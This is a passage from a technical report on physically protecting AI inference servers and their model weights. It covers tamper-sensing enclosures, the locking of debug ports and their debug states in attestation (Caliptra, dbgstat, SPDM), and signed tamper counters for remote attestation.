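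At start-up, a circuit measures the capacitances and computes the key from them. The key decrypts the data or firmware that the protected hardware needs. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements change, the computed key is wrong and the data stays encrypted. The enclosure needs no battery while switched off, because there is no stored key to erase. This would avoid the coin cell and battery checks that an intrusion latch needs.

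Petrie and Aarne point out that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so they suggest adding active sensors. They also note that the key passes through wires and registers whenever the hardware computes it, where an intruder with fine probes might read it. The designer can reduce this risk by placing those parts where nobody can reach them without first destroying the cover.

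Another weakness affects attempts to disable stolen or misused accelerators. If each accelerator's cover produces the key to its firmware, damaging the cover makes the firmware unreadable. But a well-resourced owner needs only one decrypted copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, to run every accelerator of that type. It is better to make the cover protect a key that is unique to each machine, such as the inference server's attestation key. If an intruder then damaged the cover while the server was off, the server could not sign evidence at the next start.

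Immler's cover protects a circuit board, and Staat and colleagues do not expect it to extend easily to a whole system.

### Sensing a case by radio

Staat and colleagues tried to monitor a whole server case with two antennas. One sends a radio signal, which bounces off the metal walls and the parts inside, and the other receives the mixture of reflections. This mixture serves as a fingerprint of the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting an object changes the paths of the waves and therefore the fingerprint.

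The system first records a reference while the server is known to be intact, and then compares each new measurement with it. At each radio frequency $k$, let $a_k$ be the strength of the received signal now and $b_k$ its strength in the reference. The difference at that frequency is

$$d_k = 1 - \frac{2a_k b_k}{a_k^2 + b_k^2}.$$

$d_k$ is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A signal that doubles in strength gives $d_k = 0.2$, whether it was initially strong or weak, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages $d_k$ over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

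#### The needle tests

To test the method, Staat and colleagues built a robot that lowered metal needles through holes in a lid, imitating an intruder with a probe. They used needles because a system that detects a thin one should also detect larger changes, and in a separate measurement, opening the lid did have a stronger effect. They first tested an aluminium box, then a working Dell PowerEdge 2850 server.

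| Set-up | Needle | Holes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 0.3 mm thick, lowered in steps to 56 mm | 84 | A noticeable change from a depth of about 10 mm |
| Empty box | 0.1 to 2 mm thick | 21 | Even the 0.1 mm needle detectable at 16 mm |
| Box with a mat that absorbs radio waves | 0.3 mm thick, 45 mm deep | 416 | Detectable at every hole, but by a smaller margin |
| Running server, laboratory instrument | 1 mm thick, 40 mm deep | 117 | 114 to 116 holes detected |
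| Running server, cheap radio chips | 1 mm thick, 40 mm deep | 117 | 90 to 108 holes detected |

Tampering is harder to detect in a running server because its fans move and its parts expand as they warm up. During the ten-day test, the researchers switched the processors between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C and altered the fingerprint even without tampering. To reduce this effect, the researchers took 300 measurements of the undisturbed server under varying load before the test and excluded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step needs no trial attacks, so a manufacturer could do it for every server.

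The researchers avoided false alarms in the table's results by setting the threshold just above the highest legitimate measurement in the test. An operator would have to set it in advance, without knowing future conditions, and would probably choose a higher threshold, which would make the system miss more needles. The test also used only one server with 4 GB of memory, which is much smaller and simpler than an AI server.

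The 117 holes also covered only part of the server. The lid had 636 holes, 170 of which gave a needle a clear way down. Staat and colleagues left out 53 of those 170, nearly all because the antennas barely covered that part of the case. More antennas could fill such gaps. Coverage is also weak near the walls, and the researchers expect that an intruder could work from below on the underside of the main board.

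#### Using it on an AI server

For the memory attacks described earlier, radio sensing has a clear advantage over a lid switch, because an interposer left on the memory bus should keep changing the reflections even after the lid is closed and the switch has returned to "Normal". Nobody has tested this with an interposer, and a small board next to a large DIMM might affect the reflections less than its size suggests. Opening the lid would be much easier to detect than the interposer.

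Speed is not a serious problem for this purpose. One measurement took about 0.25 seconds with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap radio chips. The prototype averaged ten measurements, so detection would take about 2.5 or 7 seconds. An intruder who needs three minutes to fit an interposer would still be at work when the alarm went out. The delay matters more if the intruder is trying to cut the circuit that erases the keys.

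The radio chips cost less than $5 each and the prototype used two, so the parts should be a small expense for an AI server. Most of the effort would go into placing antennas and calibrating the system for each server model. Unlike a mesh, the system can record a new reference after a repair, which suits a machine that technicians have to open. But any device already in the case becomes part of the new reference, so someone has to inspect the server before re-arming the sensor.

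The tests did not cover transport, humidity, strong vibration or years of ageing. An intruder might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would reflect less than solid metal. Jamming the signal sets off the alarm, so it does not help an intruder who wants to stay hidden, but it could help one who only wants to take the server out of service. Like the intrusion latch, the sensor needs a battery, and a loss of power must be treated as tampering.

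A later paper, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), combines the method with a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves.

### A rotating enclosure

Götte and Scheuermann proposed a moving enclosure. Their security module rotates constantly at more than 500 revolutions per minute, so an intruder cannot hold a drill or probe against one spot without stopping the rotation or matching it. Staat and colleagues mention the design as a creative alternative.

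A motion sensor on the rotating part can detect an attempt to stop it. At 500 revolutions per minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis experiences an acceleration of

$$\omega^2 r = \left(\frac{2\pi \times 500}{60}\right)^2 \times 0.1 \approx 274\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

or about 28 times the Earth's gravity. Even a moderate slowdown would change that reading clearly. Because the motion keeps tools away from the surface, the mesh can be coarser and cheaper than one that has to stop a fine drill by itself.

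A rotating enclosure suits a small module that holds keys. A server tray nearly fills its rack slot and has thick power, network and coolant connections at fixed points, which leaves little room for an enclosure to turn around it. An operator could still use a rotating module for the key service that the inference server depends on.

### A sensor bonded to the chip

AMD's Versal TR puts the sensor inside the chip package. Most fast chips sit face down, so the bare silicon on their back faces up. Silicon lets near-infrared light through, so someone who removes the package lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. The protective meshes on many chips are on the other side and do not detect this.

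According to TechRadar, AMD covers the whole back of the chip with a second piece of silicon that contains an array of sensors. If someone tampers with this layer or removes it, the chip will not boot. AMD also describes a "cryptographic binding" between the two pieces, which probably means each protective layer works only with its own chip, so an intruder cannot fit a replacement. The chips have an improved detector for sudden voltage changes and a new one that detects attacks on two supply lines at once.

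The idea is older than AMD's product. The French research institute CEA-Leti showed a shield for the back of a chip in 2017. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences worked well but were expensive and needed a custom design. AMD would offer the protection in a standard part. Each Versal TR chip fits the same board as an ordinary version already on sale, so customers can develop on that version first.

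AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and says the protection covers only specified attack methods. Independent tests cannot begin until the first samples are available in 2027.

Versal TR would not have stopped the attacks on the inference server, even if AMD built the same layer into its server CPUs. WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop work on the memory bus outside the chip and do not touch the back of the processor. A sensor there protects against more expensive attacks by a well-equipped laboratory.

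AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) places an attack through the back of the company's older 7-series chips outside their threat model. AMD still advises customers at higher risk to consider potting, or tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. On AMD's Zynq chips, an optional block of logic called SecMon monitors the debug port and can erase a battery-backed key. The manufacturer of the finished product can also connect tamper sensors from elsewhere in the system to SecMon. This connection is not automatic, so a buyer cannot assume that a product containing the chip has it.

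### Where to draw the boundary in an AI server

An enclosure for AI hardware could surround a single chip or a much larger unit, and Petrie and Aarne compare several sizes. They focus on accelerators, so the table's entries on whether each enclosure would also protect the inference server's DIMMs are separate inferences.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Covers the DIMMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
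| Chip | Protection can start early in the supply chain, and tampering takes advanced tools | Data leaving the chip needs encryption | No |
| Accelerator board | A failure affects only one accelerator | Each accelerator model needs its own design | No |
| Server tray | One design can follow standard tray dimensions | Several accelerators become hard to repair | Yes, if the CPUs are in the tray |
| Rack | Needs the least adaptation to particular accelerators | One break-in exposes every accelerator inside | Yes |

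A chip-level boundary relies on encryption to protect everything outside it, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited weaknesses in that encryption. This boundary could still protect weights in an accelerator's own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. If a server also passes weights and keys through DIMMs, the tray is the smallest boundary that would keep an interposer out.

#### Heat and openings

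One Nvidia B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let it out. A boundary between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the boundary, air or liquid has to cross it.

The case needs openings for air, and an intruder can put a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path into the case. A radio sensor could include the foam's shape in its fingerprint and detect cuts to it. Staat and colleagues did not test such a foam, and it would have to stay in place under strong airflow without setting off false alarms.

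Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. The coolant pipes can pass through the wall, perhaps with a protective layer inside the pipes, or the liquid can circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger at the wall. This second design has no pipe leading from the outside to the chips, but the heat exchanger takes up space and can leak or fail. Radio sensing might work less well in a liquid-cooled tray, because water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies and the absorbing mat in Staat's box reduced the detection margin.

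Power and network cables also have to cross the enclosure's boundary. The enclosure does not protect data on a network cable outside it, so Petrie and Aarne would encrypt that traffic before it leaves the enclosure.

#### Repair

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure again after closing it, which makes every failed part inside a permanent loss. The chance of at least one failure rises quickly with the number of accelerators. If each has a probability $p$ of needing repair in a year, the chance that an enclosure with $n$ of them needs at least one is

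$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For illustration, if $p$ is 5 percent, a tray with four accelerators has a 19 percent chance of needing repair within a year, and a rack of 72 has a chance of over 97 percent.

A manufacturer could seal in spare accelerators so the system keeps running after a few fail. At the same assumed failure rate, a rack of 72 would lose between three and four a year, so it would need about 14 spares, or roughly a fifth more accelerators, to stay at full strength for four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent, about 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. Permanent sealing at rack level therefore looks affordable only if failures are much rarer than in this example. Spares are easier to use in a design like Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where accelerators connect through central switches, than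 in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

The alternative is an enclosure that authorised staff can open, with an inspection and a new sensor reference afterwards. This suits ordinary data-centre work better, but security then depends partly on the inspection. A technician who can both open the tray and approve its return to service could leave an interposer inside.

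#### Response and remaining risks

An enclosure's response to an intrusion should depend on what its owner wants to prevent. To protect secrets, it should erase all data and keys. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal attracts attention even if an intruder cuts the connection before an alarm gets out. This could also help the inference server, because the services that accept its SVID would not have to depend on receiving an alarm.

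Petrie and Aarne consider permanently destroying the chip to enforce rules on an owner who might break in openly. The enclosure could discharge capacitors into the chip, set one-time switches inside it or ignite a reactive material on its surface. A false alarm would then ruin an accelerator, whereas a company that only wants to protect its own weights can erase the keys and reload them after an inspection.

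Petrie and Aarne believe that state-backed attackers can probably defeat even the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. That cost still matters to someone who has to break into thousands of accelerators, but much less to a thief who needs one copy of a model's weights.

The security modules from IBM and Private Machines show that manufacturers can build small tamper-responsive enclosures, and the radio experiment shows that a sensor can monitor most of a server case. A design for AI hardware must combine these abilities while still allowing the cooling and repair that accelerators need. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the prototype they describe measures an accelerator's power use and does not test an enclosure.

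## How debug access is locked, detected and reported

Even if an AI server is sealed against drills and probes, an intruder may still get into its chips through the debug ports that manufacturers build in for their own engineers. An intruder who finds one unlocked can read a chip's contents without damaging anything.

### What debug ports are for

The best-known debug port is JTAG, which needs only four or five wires. Factories first used it to check the solder joints on circuit boards. On a processor, it can also let an engineer pause a program, read or change memory and registers (the small stores for the values in use), and then resume the program. A serial console is a simpler text connection. It prints start-up messages and often provides a command line, which may give full control of the operating system. Processor makers also have their own debug links, some of which work over a USB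 connector.

A server maker cannot omit these ports. Chip factories use them to test every chip, through built-in circuits that load values and read back the results, and board factories use them to find bad solder joints. When a server fails in a data centre, engineers may need to examine the failed chip to find out whether thousands of others have the same fault. Leaving the connector off the finished board doesn't remove the port, because an intruder can solder wires to the bare contacts.

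Manufacturers therefore keep the ports but lock them. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) lists disabling JTAG among the safeguards for a server's supply chain. The document contains requirements written for the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs.

The CHIPS Alliance, which publishes open chip designs, illustrates the risk with a debug feature that shows an operator the raw, unencrypted registers of any customer's program. On the inference server, this feature would bypass memory encryption, because the processor encrypts data only on its way out to the DIMMs.

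### What debug monitoring can detect

People use "debug monitoring" for three different functions, and a product may have only one of them.

| Function | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cable sensing | Something plugged into the debug connector | Wires soldered elsewhere, and whether the port is unlocked |
| Unlock records | Successful and failed attempts to unlock a port | Use of a port that needs no unlocking |
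| Debug status in signed evidence | Whether debugging is on or, in some formats, has been on | Failed attempts, and ports outside the root of trust's control |

A passive probe, such as a wire on the serial console's output line or an interposer that records memory-bus traffic, listens without sending commands. There is therefore no unlock to record, and the chip's debug status doesn't change. A cable sensor detects the probe only if the intruder uses the monitored connector. Evidence that debugging is off is thus no evidence against a memory-bus attack such as TEE.fail.

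Cable sensing can give the earliest warning, before anyone has unlocked anything, but it also reacts when technicians plug in cables for legitimate work. Some microcontrollers for cars similarly have a monitor that treats unexpected activation of their debug logic as a fault, so engineers have to turn it off before connecting a debugger. On a server, an intruder might turn off such a monitor first, so management software should also log changes to it.

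### From factory test to return for repair

A chip's debug ports need to be open in the factory and locked in a data centre. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, controls debug access through a series of life-cycle states. Caliptra reuses the life-cycle controller from OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip. One-time fuses store the state, so a chip can only move forward through the series. The CHIPS Alliance defines the main states as follows.

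| State | Purpose | Debug access in Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | New, unprogrammed chip | None |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | Full |
| TEST_LOCKED | Protection in transit | None |
| MANUF | Loading the chip's own secrets | Chip-level debugging on, factory test functions off |
| PROD | Normal use | Off, unless someone completes an authenticated unlock |
| PROD_END | Normal use, with no later move to RMA | The same as PROD |
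| RMA | Return to the manufacturer for diagnosis | Full |
| SCRAP | End of life | None, except a port for reading the state |

Moving a Caliptra chip from PROD to RMA takes a secret token and a signal on a dedicated pin. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* requires a different RMA token for every chip, so a stolen token works on only one chip. A chip in RMA cannot return to production, so the server's owner needs a replacement.

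The PROD_END state has different consequences in the two designs. In OpenTitan, it permanently disables debugging, because the chip can no longer enter RMA and has no other unlock. A Caliptra chip in PROD_END can't enter RMA either, but it still accepts an authenticated unlock. A buyer who wants a chip that nobody can ever debug therefore has to check what the state permits in that design.

Both specifications reserve SCRAP for deliberate retirement and exclude it as an automatic defence, even though a chip in that state runs no programs and can be put there without the owner's consent. For automatic responses, the CHIPS Alliance recommends connecting any clock or voltage monitors to the life-cycle controller's escalation interface, which can move the chip to a secure state when a reading is abnormal.

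### Unlocking a chip in service

Caliptra lets an authorised engineer debug a chip in the PROD state without moving it to RMA. The procedure is a challenge and response, which proves that the engineer has access to a private key without sending that key to the chip:

1. The engineer applies a signal to a "debug intent" pin before the chip comes out of reset, and sets a request bit.
2. Caliptra's hardware detects the signal and erases its secrets. The debug ports are still closed at this point.
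3. The engineer's equipment requests an unlock level. Caliptra supports eight levels by default.
4. Caliptra replies with its 32-byte device identifier and a 48-byte random number.
5. The holder of the private keys for that level signs this challenge. The response repeats the identifier, level and random number, and adds two public keys and two signatures.
6. Caliptra compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public keys with the one stored for that level, and then uses the keys to check the signatures.
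7. If the checks succeed, Caliptra writes the granted level to a register. The rest of the chip then opens the functions that its manufacturer assigned to that level.

The identifier stops a response for one chip from unlocking another, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old response. Each debug level has its own stored hash, so a key for limited debugging cannot unlock every level. The two signatures use different mathematics, so the lock should stay secure if someone breaks only one of them, and one was chosen to withstand quantum computers. In the factory, Caliptra uses a simpler check that compares the hash of a secret token with a value in the fuses.

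Firmware can also run the challenge after start-up, but only if the debug-intent signal was present before the chip came out of reset, so malicious software cannot start an unlock on its own. An intruder with a stolen key would have to reach the pin and reset the chip. If the chip is the inference server's processor, the operator would see the reset as an interruption of service.

An invalid unlock request sets a failure bit. To create a record of attempted unlocks, management software has to read the bit and copy it to a log outside the chip.

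Arm, whose processor designs are in many server chips, has its own scheme called Authenticated Debug Access Control. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)* describes it as limiting debugging to authorised people and to selected parts of a device, depending on the device's life-cycle state. The specification (Arm, 2022) has separate commands for authentication and for changes of state, and formats for the certificates and tokens involved.

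OpenTitan does not permit temporary debug unlocks in production. Its designers would want such an unlock to end after a fixed time and a fixed number of restarts, which requires a protected timer and a counter that survives power loss. They also object that an outsider with debug access can take over the device without its processor detecting it. Forbidding the unlock is safer, and it is easy to accept for a small security chip that costs little to replace. Caliptra can sit inside an expensive processor or accelerator, where losing the whole part each time a fault is difficult to diagnose would cost much more.

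### Why secrets have to go first

Caliptra must put its signing key out of reach before it opens its debug port, because the debug status is only as reliable as the key used to sign it. If the port opened before anything was erased, an intruder with a stolen unlock key could read the unique device secret, the random value from which the chip derives its identity keys. After relocking the chip and leaving, the intruder could use those keys to sign evidence that debugging had never been on.

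When Caliptra is unlocked for debugging, it clears the working copies of its secrets, but the permanent values remain in the fuses. The chip can return to its locked state only through a cold boot, which is a complete restart. According to the CHIPS Alliance, an unlocked Caliptra uses debug values instead of some production keys.

The erasure covers only Caliptra's own secrets. If the surrounding chip holds decrypted weights or users' prompts, the chip's manufacturer has to make sure that these are erased too.

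OpenTitan adds a second protection by including the life-cycle state in the calculation of its keys. In simplified form,

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}(S, m),$$

where KDF is a function that derives keys, $S$ is the chip's root secret and $m$ is its life-cycle state. A chip that moves from PROD to RMA still has the same $S$, but the new $m$ gives different keys, and data encrypted under the old ones stays unreadable. The hardware also erases the owner's data from flash storage before the move. Together these measures prevent the manufacturer, which controls the RMA token, from using a returned chip to impersonate its owner.

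Caliptra includes its debug status in the measurements that it takes at every cold boot and every firmware update without a restart. It keeps one current measurement and one cumulative measurement, which it updates as

$$h_{\text{new}} = H(h_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $d$ is the new data. Later firmware can add to the cumulative value but can't remove an earlier entry. The certificate for the first layer of Caliptra's firmware also carries a DEBUG flag if the chip is unlocked.

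Erasure can destroy evidence that engineers using the port need, because a fault may depend on exactly what was in memory when the chip failed. For this reason, Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock*, part of the manual for a family of microcontrollers, recommends a mode that preserves flash and working memory. On an AI server, such a mode would let anyone with the unlock key read the model's weights. An operator can avoid this conflict by reproducing the fault on a test machine with a worthless model.

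### The debug claim in an attestation token

The Entity Attestation Token is a standard format for evidence and for verdicts about that evidence. The internet standards body IETF published the format as RFC 9711. A token consists of labelled statements called claims. The `dbgstat` claim gives the debug status and covers JTAG, diagnostic hardware inside chips, and privileged software that can inspect memory across the system.

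| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | enabled | At least one debug facility is on |
| 1 | disabled | All are off now, but may have been on before and may come on again |
| 2 | disabled-since-boot | All are off and have been since the device started |
| 3 | disabled-permanently | As 2, and only the named manufacturer can ever turn one on |
| 4 | disabled-fully-and-permanently | Nobody can turn one on |

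Each value from 2 upwards includes the conditions of the values below it, except "enabled", so a verifier can set a minimum. A sensible rule for the inference server is $\texttt{dbgstat} \geq 2$, because a rule that rejects only "enabled" would accept a server that someone had been debugging a minute earlier.

Value 3 is weaker than its name suggests, because the manufacturer can still turn debugging on. A token that reports value 3 must include the manufacturer's identifier, so the verifier can at least identify that manufacturer. Value 3 may be accurate for a Caliptra chip if only the manufacturer holds its unlock keys, but if the server's owner holds some of them, the highest accurate value is 2.

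A complex device can describe its parts in separate submodules, and the debug status of one does not apply to another. Suppose the inference server's token gives `dbgstat` as 2 for the whole server but has no `dbgstat` claim in the GPU's submodule. A missing claim always means "not reported", so the verifier must not assume that the GPU's debug port is locked. The Open Compute Project makes `dbgstat` mandatory in its version of the format, so a verifier that expects this version can reject a token without it.

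Even value 2 covers only the time since the last start. An intruder could debug the server, restart it and leave, and the next token would again have the value 2. Three optional claims help the verifier detect restarts. `uptime` gives the seconds since the last start, `bootcount` counts starts, and `bootseed` is a value that differs from one start to the next. If the verifier's last token had a boot count of 41 and the next has 43, the verifier received no token from boot 42, and debugging might have been on then.

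### Debug mode in SPDM

DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines a protocol that the BMC or another controller in a server can use to check the state of a GPU or network card. The controller requests measurements and the device returns them, signed if the controller requested a signature. Without a signature, anyone with access to the connection could have changed the measurements.

SPDM reserves measurement number 0xFE for the device's mode, which it describes in four fields of four bytes each. Two fields describe operating modes, which correspond roughly to life-cycle states: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return for repair, and decommissioned. Of the other two, `DeviceModeCapabilities` shows which debug conditions the device can report, and `DeviceModeState` shows which are true.

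| Bit | Meaning of a 1 in `DeviceModeState` |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-invasive debugging is on |
| 1 | Invasive debugging is on |
| 2 | Non-invasive debugging has been on since the last reset |
| 3 | Invasive debugging has been on since the last reset |
| 4 | Invasive debugging has been on at least once since the device left manufacturing mode |

Invasive debugging can stop a processor or change its contents, while non-invasive debugging only observes, for example by recording which instructions run. The difference matters little for the secrecy of model weights, since observing may be enough to expose them. Non-invasive debugging has no lifetime bit, so a restart removes the last sign of it.

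A verifier has to read the two fields together. A 0 in the state field means "no" only if the same bit in the capabilities field is 1. If both are 0, the device cannot report that condition. A policy that checks only for an all-zero state field would therefore pass a device that reports none of the conditions.

SPDM's fields carry more information than `dbgstat` about whether a chip has been debugged. A `dbgstat` value of "disabled" could come from a chip that someone debugged recently or from one that keeps no debug history, and SPDM distinguishes the two. Unlike `dbgstat`, however, SPDM does not distinguish a permanently closed port from one that is only currently locked.

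A device may also report debug access in its own fields. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements of the ConnectX-9 network card, which do not include DMTF's device-mode measurement. Measurement 14 instead covers three kinds of debug token, which are permissions that unlock special functions. For each kind, one bit shows whether a token has been applied since the last reset, and another shows whether a token is in use. All of these bits are 0 in Nvidia's file of expected values, so a verifier that compares the measurement with the file rejects a card in either condition without a special rule.

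### Debug settings of protected virtual machines

A TEE can have a debug setting that lets the host inspect a protected virtual machine so that developers can find faults in their software. This setting is separate from any physical port.

| Product | Setting | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | DEBUG, bit 19 of the guest policy | The hypervisor may decrypt and change the virtual machine's memory |
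| Intel TDX | DEBUG, bit 0 of the virtual machine's attributes | The host can access the virtual machine's private memory and processor state |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Debug mode, chosen at launch | The enclave's console output becomes readable from the parent virtual machine |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | DevTools mode | The GPU follows the steps of the protected mode, with protections relaxed for developers' tools |

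AMD and Intel include their debug settings in the signed evidence, and the verifier has to check the debug bit. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, the measurements in the attestation document are all zeros when an enclave runs in debug mode. A key service that requires a particular program's measurements therefore refuses the enclave even if nobody wrote a rule about debugging.

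The AMD, Intel and Amazon debug settings are fixed when the virtual machine or enclave starts, so a separate field for its earlier debug state is unnecessary. If AMD's bit is 1, the hypervisor was allowed to debug the machine, and a verifier should assume that it did. A 0 in the AMD or Intel bit does not show whether someone used the processor's JTAG port, so the verifier needs separate evidence about JTAG use.

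### A port that was open earlier in the same boot

Suppose the inference server starts at 9:00. Someone unlocks invasive debugging on one of its accelerators at 9:40 and locks it again at 9:55. The verifier requests evidence at 10:00. Assume that the accelerator reports its status correctly in both standard formats and can report all five of SPDM's debug conditions. The network-card column describes a parallel case, in which someone applied a debug-firmware token to a ConnectX-9 and then stopped using the token.

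| Time | `dbgstat` | SPDM `DeviceModeState` | ConnectX-9, measurement 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30, before the unlock | 2, disabled-since-boot | 0x00 | 0x0 |
| 9:45, debugging on | 0, enabled | 0x1A | 0xC |
| 10:00, debugging off again | 1, disabled | 0x18 | 0x4 |
| After a restart | 2, disabled-since-boot | 0x10 | 0x0 |

The SPDM value at 10:00 is 0x18, or $24 = 2^3 + 2^4$, so bits 3 and 4 are set. It directly shows that invasive debugging has been on since the last reset. With `dbgstat`, the verifier can only infer from the drop from 2 to 1 that this may have happened. A verifier that had not seen the earlier token could not tell whether someone had used the port or the accelerator kept no history. Both cases fail the rule $\texttt{dbgstat} \geq 2$.

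The verifier should reject the accelerator for the rest of that boot, because locking the port at 9:55 did not undo what was done through it earlier. Whoever used the port could have copied the weights, changed a program in memory or read a key, and the effects of any of these would outlast the debug session. After the rejection, other services should also withdraw credentials that the server obtained earlier.

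Palmer and colleagues allow a server to admit a suspect component with reduced functions, exclude it or disable it. Excluding an accelerator might be enough if it had not yet received any secrets. The accelerator in this example had held decrypted weights for 40 minutes, so excluding it protects future data but not the model.

An authorised repair leads to the same immediate verdict, since the fields do not identify the person at the port. If there is a matching repair order and the chip erased its secrets before opening the port, as Caliptra does, a cold boot followed by clean evidence could be enough to return the chip to service. If the chip did not erase its secrets, the operator should treat its attestation key as stolen and stop accepting it, because a restart does not change a copied key.

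On a Caliptra chip, the pattern at 10:00 would be alarming for another reason. Caliptra can relock only through a cold boot, so its own debug port should never be on and then off within one boot. Evidence of this would suggest a different debug facility on the chip, a faulty implementation or a false report.

After the restart, bit 4 is the only trace left in the standard fields, so a policy that ignores it loses the only warning about a session the verifier missed. But rejecting every device with the bit set would retire every accelerator that an engineer had ever debugged invasively in service. The operator can instead keep a list of devices with approved past debugging and reject any other device that has the bit set. This works only once per device, because the bit stays at 1 and a second, unauthorised session would not change it. For listed devices, the verifier has to rely on frequent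 checks and boot counts to make sure it has examined every session.

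## Making a tamper event part of attestation

When someone opens a server that runs OpenBMC, the software produces an unsigned log entry and an unsigned status value. A service that revokes credentials based on either one depends on the BMC to report correctly. Attestation can remove this dependence by signing the sensor's reading, but the standard evidence formats cover firmware, software and debug ports, not the chassis.

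### Why a log entry is weak grounds for revocation

Anyone who controls the BMC also controls its log. Operators manage BMCs over the network, so an intruder may gain that control without entering the building, and could then switch off the intrusion-detection program before an accomplice lifts the lid. An administrator's password may be enough to reset the sensor, since Redfish in Manual mode lets management software set it back to "Normal".

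If the identity service revokes the inference server's SVID whenever the log records an opened lid, someone who can forge entries could take a healthy server out of service, or every server in the building if all the BMCs share a password. They could also hide a real opening by forging a "Normal" status.

Suppressing an entry is even easier. Many BMCs have their own network cable, which an intruder behind the rack can unplug before opening the lid. A rule that acts only on reported openings would then miss the intrusion.

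An intruder who controls the network could also delay the entry. Some of the memory attacks described earlier take about three minutes, so a ten-minute delay would be enough. The timestamp gives little protection, because it comes from the BMC's own clock. An intruder could also replay an old "Normal" reading after the lid has come off. An encrypted connection stops outsiders from doing this on the network, but not someone who controls the BMC or the log collector.

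### The roles in RFC 9334

The IETF's RFC 9334 (2023) divides remote attestation into roles, which help show what each party would have to do before a lid sensor's reading could count as evidence.

| Role | Task | For a lid event on the inference server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, through its root of trust |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key and abilities | The manufacturer, which would also have to vouch for the sensor's wiring |
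| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The operator, who knows about authorised repairs |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and gives a verdict | The same service that checks the firmware |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The identity service and the key service |

The verifier and the relying party each have an owner, who sets the policy for it.

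Lid events are harder to fit into these roles than firmware is. A firmware maker can publish one set of expected measurements that covers every server of a model. But each server has its own repair history, so the operator has to keep a separate expected value for each machine and update it after every authorised opening.

RFC 9334 also describes two ways for a verdict to reach the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server obtains a verdict and presents it wherever it needs access. The passport model is faster, but a server that obtained its verdict at 9:00 can still present it after someone opens the lid at 9:05. The inference server's SVID has the same weakness because it rests on an earlier verdict.

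### The path from latch to verdict

To give the verifier a reading that it can check, the server would need the following path:

1. An intrusion latch records the opening, even if the server has no power.
2. At the next start, the root of trust reads the latch over its own wire. If the BMC read the latch and passed the value on, the signature would prove only that the BMC had supplied that value.
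3. If the latch has flipped, the root of trust raises a tamper counter that nobody can lower. Only then does it reset the latch, so a power failure between the two actions can cause a double count but cannot hide an opening. While the server is running, the root of trust also raises the counter whenever the live switch opens.
4. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
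5. The root of trust reads the live switch and signs the result together with the nonce and the counter.
6. The verifier checks the signature and applies its policy.
7. The verifier sends its verdict to the identity service and the key service.

In symbols, the server returns the values $n$, $s$ and $c$ with a signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_K(n, s, c),$$

where $K$ is the root of trust's private key, $n$ is the nonce, $s$ is the present state of the lid (0 for closed) and $c$ is the tamper counter. The verifier accepts only if the signature is valid, $n$ is the number it has just sent, $s = 0$, and $c$ equals $c^*$, the last value that the operator approved.

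Suppose $c^*$ is 7 for the inference server. Someone unplugs it, opens it for five minutes, closes the lid and restarts it. The firmware measurements are unchanged and the lid is closed, but the counter is now 8, so the verifier rejects the server. It stays rejected even if someone restarts it again or clears the BMC's log. If an inspection finds nothing wrong, the operator sets $c^*$ to 8, and the next unannounced opening will raise the counter to 9. SPDM's lifetime debug bit cannot reveal a second debug session because the first has already set it.

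An intruder cannot forge this answer without $K$, and cannot replay an earlier answer because it contains the wrong nonce. The verifier can also set a deadline and treat a missed deadline as a failure, in case an intruder delays or suppresses the answer.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the tamper switch reading it covers may be old. If the root of trust stored the switch's state at start-up and signed that stored value in response to a later challenge, the verifier would receive a new signature on an old reading. The manufacturer therefore has to make the root of trust read the switch after the challenge arrives.

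A log entry is still useful alongside signed evidence. If a BMC reports an opened lid, the verifier can immediately send a challenge and base its decision on the signed response. A forged entry then causes one extra check instead of an outage. If an intruder suppresses the entry, the next scheduled check can still detect that the lid was opened.

#### Two chips, one machine

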